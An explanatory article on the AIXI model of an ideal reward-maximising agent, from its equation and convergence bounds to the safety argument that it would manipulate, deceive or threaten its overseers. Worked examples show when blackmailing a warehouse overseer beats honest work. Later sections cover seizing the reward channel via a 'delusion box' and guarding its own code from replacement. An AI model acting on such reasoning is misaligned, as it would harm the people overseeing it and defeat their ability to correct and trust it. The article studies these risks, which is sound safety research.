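# AIXI and the manipulation of its overseers: what an ideal reward-maximising agent would do to the people who reward it

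## How AIXI predicts, plans and chooses

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to predict an unknown sequence with decision theory, which covers how to act when outcomes are uncertain. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings but has unlimited computing power. At every step, it takes the action that it expects to bring the highest total numerical reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but acknowledged that no computer could run it.

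AIXI matters to AI safety because any human overseers who give the agent its reward are part of the environment it learns to predict, and its actions can affect them as they can affect anything else there. Hutter raised the question of whether such an agent would do what its overseers want or get more reward by manipulating them. Researchers have disagreed about the answer since, although they argue from the same short piece of mathematics.

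### The loop

The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept consisting of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward can be very sparse, such as +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it, and 0 at all other times. The environment is everything outside the agent, including its overseers. The agent's own computation is assumed not to be part of the environment, an assumption known as the Cartesian boundary.

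Without the reward, the agent and its environment would be interchangeable, since each reads what the other writes. Hutter explained that he broke this symmetry because humans will eventually be the environment that the agent deals with, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

An agent that already knew the rules of its environment would only have to calculate what to do. Hutter calls this agent AIμ, where the Greek letter mu stands for the true environment. With unlimited computing power, it could easily play perfect chess. Calculation alone is not enough for driving a car, because nobody can write down the rules of traffic, weather and other drivers in advance. AIXI calculates in the same way as AIμ, but it replaces the unknown true environment with a guess, written with the Greek letter xi, which gives AIXI its name.

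### Guessing the environment

Solomonoff's idea, from 1964, was to treat every computer program as a hypothesis. Fix a universal computer, one that can run any program. Each program that takes in actions and puts out percepts describes a possible environment, and a program $\ell$ bits long gets a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$. That is the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Short programs therefore start with far more weight than long ones, though no program starts with none. These weights make up the universal prior. (They depend somewhat on which universal computer one fixes.)

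A simple example uses two programs, one 10 bits long and the other 13. Programs that describe anything interesting would be much longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the left of two buttons. The 13-bit program does the same for a hundred cycles, then rewards the right button instead. Their starting weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter program.

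Suppose the agent presses left a hundred times and gets a reward each time. Both programs predicted every reward, so the odds are still 8 to 1. No amount of evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well can change their relative odds. In cycle 101 the agent presses left again and gets no reward. The 10-bit program predicted one, and because it is deterministic, this single error eliminates it permanently.

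A hypothesis that assigns probabilities loses weight gradually, because Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by the probability it gave to what happened. If the 10-bit hypothesis predicted a fair coin toss in each cycle, and the 13-bit program predicted every toss correctly, the odds between them would be even after three cycles and 128 to 1 in favour of the longer program after ten.

Adding up the predictions of all the hypotheses, each in proportion to its weight, gives the Bayes mixture:

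$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ stands for the first $t$ percepts and $a_{1:t}$ for the corresponding actions. The sum runs over every hypothesis $\nu$ in the class $\mathcal{M}$, and $w_\nu$ is the starting weight of $\nu$. The double bar means "given these actions", because the mixture predicts only the percepts and the agent chooses the actions. Bayesian agents generally work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) notes that this is a mild requirement for AIXI, because the class includes every environment that a program can describe, even random ones.

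### The equation

Hutter fits the whole agent into one line. With $e_i$ for the percept of cycle $i$, that is, $o_i$ and $r_i$ together, it reads:

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \; \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \; \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left[ \sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i \right] \sum_{q \,:\, U(q,\, a_{1:m}) \,=\, e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is the universal computer, $q$ is a program and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum runs over every program that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, outputs exactly the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$. The percepts before cycle $k$ have already happened and the later ones are imagined, so the sum is the weight of one complete history, past and future. The condition under the summation sign excludes any program whose output doesn't match the past percepts, so AIXI needs no separate rule for learning.

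The square bracket adds up the rewards of that imagined future, from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. Multiplying this sum by the weight gives the history's contribution to the agent's expected reward.

The rest of the line alternates between averaging and choosing. For the last cycle, the sum over $e_m$ averages over everything the environment might return, and the maximum over $a_m$ picks the action with the best average. The next pair to the left does the same for the cycle before, assuming the agent will choose well in the last one. This continues back to the present, where "arg max" gives the action with the best average. The agent takes that action, receives a real percept and repeats the calculation. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax. It resembles the minimax search of chess programs, except that it averages over possible replies instead of assuming the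 opponent's best one.

The operators have to alternate because later choices can use what earlier ones reveal. Suppose only two programs are left, again at odds of 8 to 1, and the agent can either play safe or gamble. Both programs pay 0.5 per cycle for playing safe. The likelier program pays nothing for a gamble, and the other pays 1 for every gamble. With $n$ cycles left, playing safe throughout earns $0.5n$. A single gamble settles which program is true, after which the agent can do whatever is best for the remaining cycles. On average that plan earns

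$$\tfrac{1}{9}\, n + \tfrac{8}{9} \cdot 0.5\,(n-1) = \frac{5n-4}{9}$$

which beats $0.5n$ as soon as $n$ exceeds 8. With seven cycles to go the agent plays safe, and with nine it gambles, even though it gives the gamble only one chance in nine of paying off. Nobody has to add curiosity to AIXI. It explores when the information promises more reward later, and it stops once it is certain enough, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain.

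### How far ahead it looks

The result in that example depended on $n$, the number of future rewards that the agent counts. This number is the horizon, and Hutter called the choice of it the only significant arbitrariness in the model. An agent with a horizon of one step would play chess very badly, since the reward comes only at the end of the game. The one-line equation uses a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles, which works well if the lifetime is known in advance, but it usually isn't.

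The common alternative is discounting: later rewards count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises the expected value of

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\left(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots\right)$$

where the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1 if the rewards lie in that range. The sum never ends, but its tail soon stops mattering. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define the effective horizon as the number of steps after which all the remaining weight together is no more than some small threshold. For a threshold of 1 per cent, a discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 44 steps, and 0.99 gives 459.

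Any fixed discount factor builds in a time scale that needs justification. Hutter considered letting the horizon grow with the agent's age, and remarked that people of $k$ years seldom plan more than about $k$ years ahead. He preferred a discount based on the complexity of the cycle number, which makes the agent's effective horizon grow faster than any computable function.

Dropping the discount and letting the horizon run to infinity does not work. Hutter's counterexample is an agent that can take $l$ days of holiday after every $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days of work, and is rewarded only on holiday. If it lives for 110 days, it works for 10 and rests for 100. If it lives forever, working one more day always gains it more holiday than it loses, so it never stops working and never receives any reward. Hutter was unsure whether the choice of horizon is central or matters little as long as the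 horizon is large.

### How well it predicts

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the mixture's predictions converge quickly on the truth. Let a distribution $\mu$ generate a sequence of zeros and ones, and let $x_{<t}$ be the symbols before time $t$. If $\mu$ is computable, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\!\left[\big(\xi(0 \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(0 \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu) + \text{constant}$$

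The left-hand side is the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities of the next symbol, averaged over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce and summed over an infinite future. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The factor in front is about 0.35, so for a world whose laws take 1,000 bits to write down, the total squared error is at most about 347, plus a constant that does not depend on $\mu$. Leaving the constant aside, the prediction can be off by 0.1 or more at most about 35,000 times on average. The bound limits the number of such errors but not their timing, so a bad one can still come late.

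Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), includes a short proof that in a deterministic world the predictor makes at most as many mistakes as the true program has bits. Suppose the predictor always names the symbol to which the mixture gives the highest probability. If that symbol is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half, so the total weight of the hypotheses that fit the data falls by at least half. That total can never drop below the weight of the true program, which always fits the data. If the true program is 13 bits long, its weight is $2^{-13}$. The total starts at 1 or less, so it can halve at most 13 times, and the predictor makes at most 13 mistakes.

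In a random world, even a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes mistakes. Leike and Hutter report that if it makes $E$ mistakes, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most $E$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{E}$.

These results require the environment to be computable, and every predictor needs some condition of this kind. Leike's thesis shows that any given predictor can be defeated by a sequence that always supplies the symbol the predictor doesn't favour. The predictor then errs at least half the time forever, although the sequence contains no randomness. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so any sequence that keeps defeating it must be incomputable.

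### What the bound leaves out

The convergence result carries over from sequences to agents, but it only guarantees that the mixture becomes accurate about the history the agent actually experiences. To choose as the informed agent would, AIXI also needs accurate predictions about the actions it considers and rejects, and Hutter says explicitly that the theorem does not provide them. In the two-button example, an agent that never presses the right-hand button never learns what that button does. Programs that agree about the left-hand button but disagree about the right-hand one keep their starting odds for ever, and the agent acts on those odds.

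Hutter gives two small cases that show how much this can harm an agent's performance. In the first, the agent's first action fixes its reward at either 1 or 0 for every later cycle, and the agent has no way to know beforehand which action leads to which reward. Whatever it does, its choice is an irreparable mistake in some environment. In the second, only one of a large number of actions is rewarded. If that action is a 20-bit code, the agent may need about a million tries to find it, whereas a predictor watching a sequence of the same complexity would make about 20 errors. This is because each wrong guess at the code rules out only one possibility, while each wrong prediction rules out half of the remaining weight. Hutter correctly argues that no unbiased agent could do better, but AIXI still has a weaker guarantee than Solomonoff's predictor.

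As Genewein and colleagues formulate it, AIXI achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though it need not do best in any particular environment. Hutter also reports a proof that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. But Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that limits what AIXI can guarantee in the long run. If values range from 0 to 1, no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can guarantee that its value will end up less than 0.25 below the best attainable value in every environment.

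Shane Legg and Hutter turned the average itself into a definition of intelligence in 2007. The Legg-Hutter measure scores a policy $\pi$ by

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment $\mu$. Simple environments count for most, and every computable environment counts for something. AIXI comes top by construction, because it maximises the very average that the measure takes. That makes it the upper end of this particular scale. Whether the scale captures intelligence is a separate matter, which the mathematics cannot settle.

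### An agent that nobody can build

Evaluating the equation requires knowing which programs reproduce the history so far. AIXI is incomputable because no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever reproduce it. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI, as usually defined, is not even limit-computable, although Hutter had earlier described its actions that way. A quantity is limit-computable if some program can produce a stream of answers that eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must meet at least this standard if it is to guide practical research.

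One obstacle is ties. If two actions seem to be worth 0.5001 and 0.5000, further computation may show that they are worth exactly the same, or may never show it, and the choice can flip back and forth without end. The other obstacle is that the original definition of value, when the horizon is infinite, assumes the agent survives for ever. Leike and Hutter removed both obstacles by letting the agent settle for an action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, and by rewriting the definition of value. The resulting agent is limit-computable and still has an infinite horizon.

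Hutter had already proposed AIXItl, a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that need at most $t$ units of time per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward. AIXItl admits a program only if a formal proof, up to a set length, shows that the program never overestimates this reward. In every cycle, it runs all the admitted programs and takes the action from the one with the highest estimate.

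AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits on length ($l$) and time per cycle ($t$), provided a short proof shows that the program never overstates its expected reward. It ignores programs that act well but lack such a proof. It needs computing time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ per cycle, plus an even larger one-off amount to check the proofs. At $l = 100$ bits, enough for about a dozen characters of text, that already means some $10^{30}$ programs per cycle, so AIXItl is computable but useless in practice.

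The approximation that ran on real machines, MC-AIXI-CTW, gives up much more. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues built it around 2010. It replaces the set of all programs with a far smaller family of predictors borrowed from data compression, which work from recent history. It also samples possible futures at random instead of doing the full expectimax calculation, a technique that had recently done well in computer Go. The same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. Hutter took this as an answer to the complaint that AIXI was only a theory. The results do show that combining Bayesian prediction with planning can work at a small scale, but the guarantees for the full agent do not apply to the approximation.

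### Why theorists still use it

AIXI separates how much an agent has to observe from how long it has to compute. Hutter illustrates this with code-breaking. Given a public key and an encrypted message, AIXI has very little left to learn, because a short program can factor the key and recover the text. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but this doesn't matter because AIXI has no limit on computation. Ignoring computational limits gives a precise description of how an agent would act if it learned and planned perfectly to maximise reward, and people can then prove things about that agent. Hutter hoped that they would eventually be able to prove how it would treat human beings.

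In 2026, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, still treated AIXI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, which real systems can approach only from below. Hutter and Legg are among the report's authors, which helps explain the choice. Genewein and colleagues caution that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method together, not with the finished model. They argue that training a very large model to predict internet text is a limited approximation of Solomonoff's universal predictor. They also grant that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a modern engine.

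Agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that studies idealised agents mathematically, relies on AIXI because it describes a powerful goal-directed agent while assuming very little about the world. AIXI and all earlier agents with comparable optimality proofs model the environment, but much of practical reinforcement learning skips the model and learns directly which actions lead to more reward. Kim and Lee constructed an agent, AIQI, that also skips the model. It uses Bayesian induction to predict the return, or total discounted reward, that will follow each available action. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it acts at random. The true return for an action becomes known only many steps later, so AIQI adds returns to its record at intervals long enough for all the rewards to have arrived.

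They proved that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable value, provided its settings suit the margin. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem requires AIQI to act at random no more than once in 10,000 steps. AIQI's hypotheses must also include a correct description of the returns it will earn. This condition is delicate because those returns depend on what AIQI predicts. One known way to satisfy it uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

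The proof shows that an agent can behave near-optimally in the long run without an explicit model of the world. AIQI and AIXI still differ in what they can learn from another agent's history. If any policy can learn to act optimally from that history, AIXI can too. AIQI may go wrong, because it learns how much each action was worth when the other agent's behaviour followed it.

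## Why accurate prediction of people would become manipulation

AIXI ranks its possible actions by the reward it expects from them. When a person decides the reward, the agent can get more of it by doing what that person wants, or by manipulating them into giving more reward for less work. The conclusion that AIXI would sometimes manipulate its overseers follows from four features of the model and one claim about people, that manipulating them sometimes yields more reward than honest work. The argument doesn't assume that AIXI is malicious or wants power.

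In the closing discussion of his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (pp. 238–239), Hutter warned that clever enough agents might get more reward by "psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers', or by threatening them". He applied the point beyond AIXI: "Every intelligence superior to humans is capable of manipulating the latter." Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also reads the passage as a warning about any advanced AI that gets its reward from people. But Hutter gave no theorem to support the remark, and an agent that is able to manipulate people may still have no reason to. In 2012 he included manipulating or threatening the teacher in a list of social questions about AIXI, and gave tentative answers to several of the others but not to this one.

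### The overseer is part of what the agent predicts

For a robot run by AIXI, the environment includes the floor it drives on, the button that delivers the reward, and the overseer's eyesight, moods and memory. The model has no separate category for people. Hibbard points out that an agent whose goal is for people to value their experiences may therefore reach that goal by altering the people. In his illustration, a machine earns reward by helping someone, then performs brain surgery on them so that the reward arrives whether it helps or not.

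The step from accurate prediction to manipulation is hard to deny as long as people hand out the rewards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), by Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, proposes a different agent because AIXI would eventually degenerate into "reward hijacking", but a human operator still gives the rewards. The operator sits in a sealed room with the agent, so the design puts the outside world, but not the operator, beyond the agent's reach while the session lasts. Some critics instead attack the Cartesian boundary. *The Problem with AIXI*, an online essay in dialogue form, objects that AIXI cannot conceive of damage to its body corrupting its own memories. That is a serious fault in AIXI's beliefs about itself, but it does not affect its beliefs about the overseer.

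If the reward depends on someone's judgement, predicting the reward means predicting that person. The agent learns to do this without being programmed to. The first time the overseer marks the same work differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, hypotheses that treat her as a fixed scoring rule lose weight, and hypotheses that account for what she notices and what puts her in a good mood gain weight. To predict how she will mark a true report, the agent has to know what she will believe after reading it, and it can use the same knowledge to predict what she will believe after reading a false one.

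Hibbard contrasts two machines to show what such a model makes possible. A self-driving car's model covers roads, kerbs, cyclists and traffic signals, and cannot express an action that would manipulate or threaten people. He also imagines a company called Omniscience that gives everyone an electronic companion to talk to. The company's central server learns who influences whom and can predict which ideas will spread and how best to promote them, so persuading people is one of its ordinary options.

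AIXI may not predict its overseer well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), another paper by Leike and Hutter, shows that AIXI explores too little to overcome the bias in its prior, and that some choices of universal computer make it misbehave drastically. If the prior gives great weight to the hypothesis that any threat permanently ends all reward, AIXI never makes a threat and so never discovers that threats work. But another prior could convince it from the start that people always give in, so a bad model of the overseer makes AIXI's behaviour harder to predict without making it safer.

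### Every message is a candidate

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) describes AIXI as choosing by brute force, examining every possible action in every way the world might be. If it can send messages to the overseer, the possible actions include sending an accurate progress report, a flattering one, a false one, a bribe or a threat. AIXI values each message by the total reward it expects to follow. Its equation has no term for whether a message is true, so truth matters only through its predicted effect on the overseer's response. If the overseer would probably discover a lie and reduce the reward, the lie gets a low value. The calculation can therefore produce honest behaviour, but only while AIXI expects lying to bring no more reward than honesty.

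Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, drew a diagram of everything the agent's actions can influence when a person gives the reward by remote control. The designer wants the actions to change the state of the world, which the person then sees and scores. But the actions can also affect the person directly, what the person sees, or the reward signal on its way to the agent. In one of their scenarios, the remote works only with its owner's fingerprint and sends its signals over an encrypted channel. The household robot gets around these protections by taking the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatening to break one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward.

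They also imagine an agent that invents a drug to make people approve of anything, and another that plants false memories of good deeds it has not yet been rewarded for. In a real example they give, an agent that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand where, to an inexpert human judge, it looked as if it had.

Everitt and Hutter prove that any history in which every reward is 1 is optimal for such an agent, whatever corruption produced it. This is because no other sequence of rewards can add up to more. The standard objective therefore does not favour rewards obtained by fair means.

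Such a preference would need a separate model of what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, describes a person's behaviour as the product of what they want and how they go about getting it. An informative advertisement then counts as legitimate, while a manipulative one overrides the person's wants, as a forced injection or brain surgery would more extremely. An agent with this model could refuse to count sales it won by manipulation. But someone has to tell it how to separate people's wants from their ways of pursuing them, because, as the paper's title indicates, favouring simple explanations isn't enough to do so. AIXI would use that distinction only to help predict reward.

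People who want to replace AIXI's goal add a term that its equation lacks, so they deny that accurate prediction of people would become manipulation in their own designs. Anyone who thinks that an agent that fully understood ethics would act ethically has to deny this for AIXI itself, but AIXI's equation has no term for an ethical motive. Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses AIXI as an example of a superintelligent agent that could have essentially any goal.

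*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), by Ryan Carey and colleagues, argues that an agent's incentives let us predict its behaviour, imperfectly, if we assume only that it is smart enough to do what helps its goals. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cautions that an agent may not act on an incentive to manipulate people, and that the incentive depends on how much power the system has to influence them. AIXI does act on its incentives, because by definition it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Whether it manipulates anyone therefore depends on whether it expects more reward from manipulation than from its other options.

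### An example with numbers

Suppose AIXI runs a warehouse, and an overseer scores its work once a day from 0 to 1. Honest work scores 0.8 a day, because something usually goes wrong. Alternatively, the agent could neglect the warehouse for ten days, scoring 0 each day, while it searches the overseer's mail for something compromising. It could then threaten to publish what it found and get a score of 1 every day from then on.

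Over a horizon of $m$ days, honest work earns $0.8m$ and blackmail earns $m-10$. Blackmail is better when

$$m - 10 > 0.8\,m \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m > 50$$

With 40 days to go, honest work earns 32 and blackmail 30, so the agent keeps working. With 100 days to go, the totals are 80 and 90, so it switches to blackmail. If the agent discounts future reward instead of counting a fixed number of days, honest work is worth $0.8/(1-\gamma)$ and blackmail $\gamma^{10}/(1-\gamma)$. Blackmail is then better when $\gamma^{10} > 0.8$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.978, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps working while one with 0.99 blackmails its overseer.

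The threat may fail. If it works with probability 0.9, and failure means no reward ever again, the condition becomes $0.9(m-10) > 0.8m$ and the horizon must exceed 90 days. For a general probability of success $p$, it is

$$m > \frac{10\,p}{p - 0.8}$$

The horizon must exceed 170 days at 85 per cent and 810 days at 81 per cent. No horizon is long enough at 80 per cent or less.

This depends heavily on the punishment. Suppose the overseer refuses to give in but just sends the agent back to honest work at 0.8 a day. The condition becomes $m > 10 + 40/p$. A threat with an even chance of success is then worth making if the agent looks more than 90 days ahead, and a threat with a one-in-ten chance is worth making if it looks more than 410 days ahead.

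Giving higher marks for honest work also makes blackmail less attractive. If honest work earns 0.95 a day, even blackmail that is certain to succeed earns more reward in total only beyond 200 days, and at 0.99 only beyond 1,000. At 1 it never does. The overseer could guarantee this by giving full marks every day whatever the agent does, but then the agent could not learn from the marks how to run a warehouse.

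All these numbers are invented, and good ones for real people don't exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that researchers have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works. Some studies have shown lasting effects on people, but ethical concerns make these effects hard to test in realistic settings.

Much of the disagreement about AIXI concerns the inputs to this calculation. Hutter thinks the answers to his list of social questions probably depend on how people raise the agent. In the example, that would mean raising an agent to expect less reward from blackmail than from honest work. Designers who favour short planning horizons can accept the example's rewards and keep $m$ below the threshold. Hutter has suggested this too, in a keynote talk transcribed as *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*. He says that if an agent's episode ends when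 the operator opens the door, the agent has no incentive to do anything that would bring reward only afterwards.

### Searching for what a judge would approve

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), Armstrong imagined an AI that designs possible future worlds and shows them to human inspectors, who decide which one to bring about. A malevolent AI would offer them a siren world, which looks irresistible under inspection but conceals terrible suffering in details the inspectors never reach. It would have many places to hide the suffering, because a whole future is far more complicated than any procedure for checking it.

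Armstrong then considered the same search without the AI. The siren worlds it could have designed are still possible worlds, so an unrestricted search for worlds that pass inspection will find them without anyone intending it. Good worlds might greatly outnumber siren worlds, since hiding misery takes extra machinery, but Armstrong expected the highest scores to go to what he called marketing worlds, which have no particular evil to hide and are optimised entirely for seeming good. A population of puppets could spend all its time proving its happiness to a hypothetical observer, which really happy people don't do, so the puppets would score higher on any measure of happiness that their controller knew about. More thorough checks don't remove the problem, because the search then selects for worlds that pass those too.

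One reader objected that nobody can search through whole universes, and that a world designed to seduce him can't do so if he never sees it. Armstrong replied that people might well ask an AI to simulate the results of its plan, then glance at them and approve the plan.

AIXI runs a search of this kind in every cycle, because it ranks every available plan by how much approval it predicts. Its overseer has one advantage over Armstrong's inspectors, who judge a world once, from outside. She lives in the world that AIXI acts on and judges it again each day, so a deception has to last, but this also gives AIXI more time to manipulate her.

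Armstrong proposed searching less. If the inspectors picked at random among the worlds they found acceptable, they would probably get a decent one, because siren and marketing worlds are rare. Looking at only a thousand random worlds would also avoid these traps, but it would probably miss every good world. He guessed that they would have to examine at least a trillion worlds to find a good one, and the risk of finding a trap grows with the size of the search.

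### What unlimited computation adds

Suppose that one plan in a million would earn the maximum reward through manipulation, and that no honest plan would earn as much. An agent that considers a thousand plans at random has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a manipulative one, while an agent that considers ten million is almost certain to find one. AIXI considers every plan, so it can't overlook one, however elaborate. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) wrote that AIXI could solve, to a first approximation, any ordinary problem that a human being or an intergalactic civilisation could.

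AIXI searches honest plans as thoroughly as manipulative ones. If it can run the warehouse so well that the overseer willingly gives it the maximum reward, it will find out how, and then it has nothing to gain from blackmail. More computing power makes manipulation more likely only where people are easier to influence than to satisfy.

Computation also can't replace information about people. The essay *The Power of Intelligence* argues that there are limits to what even unbounded cognitive ability can achieve, and gives predicting the behaviour of the human brain as an example. But Armstrong and Mindermann remark that there is no theoretical limit to how successfully an agent could manipulate human actions. Both could be right, because manipulation rarely needs a detailed forecast. In the warehouse example, the agent only has to be confident enough that the overseer will give in to the threat,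 without knowing what she will say or think when she reads it. Blackmailers and confidence tricksters manage this with an ordinary understanding of people.

The argument also applies to agents with finite computing power. Muehlhauser and Hibbard point out that the safety problems they describe also arise in versions of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. A limited agent will miss most of the manipulative plans that AIXI would find, but one working plan is enough to manipulate its overseers.

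### Few actions, little data, an incorruptible judge

The argument fails for a chess program that can only make legal moves and gets its reward from another program that applies the rules. No sequence of moves threatens or flatters anybody. An agent that answers a person's questions with yes or no has only two options at each step, but there are more than a trillion possible sequences of forty answers. If the person acts on the answers, the agent can greatly influence what the person does by choosing among those sequences. The number of actions therefore matters less than whether people respond to them.

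Blocking one route to reward may also push the agent towards another. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), Roman Yampolskiy expected hiding or hardwiring the reward function to work for less capable systems. But he warned that a superintelligent system might realise its designers had deliberately limited its access to it, and try to influence them by any means necessary.

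An agent with little data is harmless in this respect at first. Hutter expected a new robot with an AIXI brain to run out of battery unless a teacher guided it initially. In the version of the warehouse example where failure means no reward ever again, blackmail can be the better plan only if the agent is more than 80 per cent sure of success, however long the horizon. Suppose it starts with even odds that the overseer would give in, and occasionally sees something that is twice as likely if she would. Two such observations bring the odds to 4 to 1, or exactly 80 per cent, so the agent keeps working honestly. A third brings them to 8 to 1, and blackmail becomes the better plan for any horizon above 100 days.

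The agent's goal never changed, and it had not misbehaved before that point. It could have collected the evidence without trying anything on the overseer, just by watching her give way to an angry customer. A long period of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what AIXI will do once it knows its overseers better.

An incorruptible judge would stop the argument at a different point. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, has a formal definition of something close to one. Let $\theta_{1:T}$ stand for what a person wants at each moment up to time $T$. The person's wants are uninfluenceable if

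$$P(\theta_{1:T} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_{1:T} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Whatever the system does, the person's wants develop as they would have without it. Few people are like that. Yampolskiy notes that people strongly prefer changing the world to fit their values over changing their values to fit the world, but that a machine could modify this preference too. The condition can also be fragile. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), studied agents that learn what to value from human feedback, and found that a small change to the environment can make such a learning process open to manipulation.

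However, AIXI could still manipulate an overseer whose values are steady. The threat to the vinyl records works because their owner always wants them intact. The person who watched the robot hand had good standards but a misleading view. The argument would fail only if the judge rewarded what the agent had actually done, never gave in to threats and was never deceived about the facts. Manipulating that judge would earn no more than doing nothing, so AIXI would do whatever the judge approved of, including anything the judge approved of by mistake. AIXI could then bypass the judge only by tampering with the reward signal between them.

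## Why the agent would aim at the reward signal itself

In AIXI's equation, a 1 that an overseer sends for good work counts the same as a 1 that the agent sends itself through a rewired cable. The wiki entry *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with an early version of this point, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users tried to train it to do. Later work examines when seizing the channel is worthwhile, and why an agent that starts with no view about where its rewards come from would come to aim at the channel rather than at what the rewards stand for.

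### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave AIXI-like agents a device that lets them choose what they see. They call it the delusion box, and it stands for any mechanism by which an agent can directly change its own inputs. Everything the world sends to the agent passes through the box, which runs a program that the agent writes. If the world sends $o^e_t$ at step $t$ and the agent has chosen the program $d_t$, the agent receives

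$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The program at first leaves everything unchanged, but a reward learner such as AIXI soon replaces it with one that reports a reward of 1 at every step.

Ring and Orseau work out how sure the agent must be that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and let $\bar r$ be the reward it expects per step if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because a real box pays 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even on the generous supposition that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

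$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work, the threshold is a probability of about 67 per cent, and if it expects 0.8, the threshold is about 83 per cent. The threshold approaches 100 per cent as the expected reward from honest work approaches the full reward.

They compared this agent with three others that learn and plan the same way but maximise something else. The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. It uses the box to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If real success takes ten steps and the faked version takes three, the agent prefers the box as long as the chance that it works is more than 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it predicts its next input correctly, so it has the box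 produce inputs it can always predict.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It aims to eliminate as many hypotheses about its environment as possible, and it can't learn about the world behind the box from output it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But an agent that only wants to learn has no particular reason to do what people want, and might well experiment on them.

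A reward learner that uses the box still has reason to protect its code. Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code, and considered a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing and makes the box output 0. By controlling the box, the agent gets full reward at every step as long as its code stays intact. Its best policy is then the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. It can also watch for threats, because it only has to falsify the reward and can let all other information through, whereas the goal-seeker and the predictor have to blind themselves to the world.

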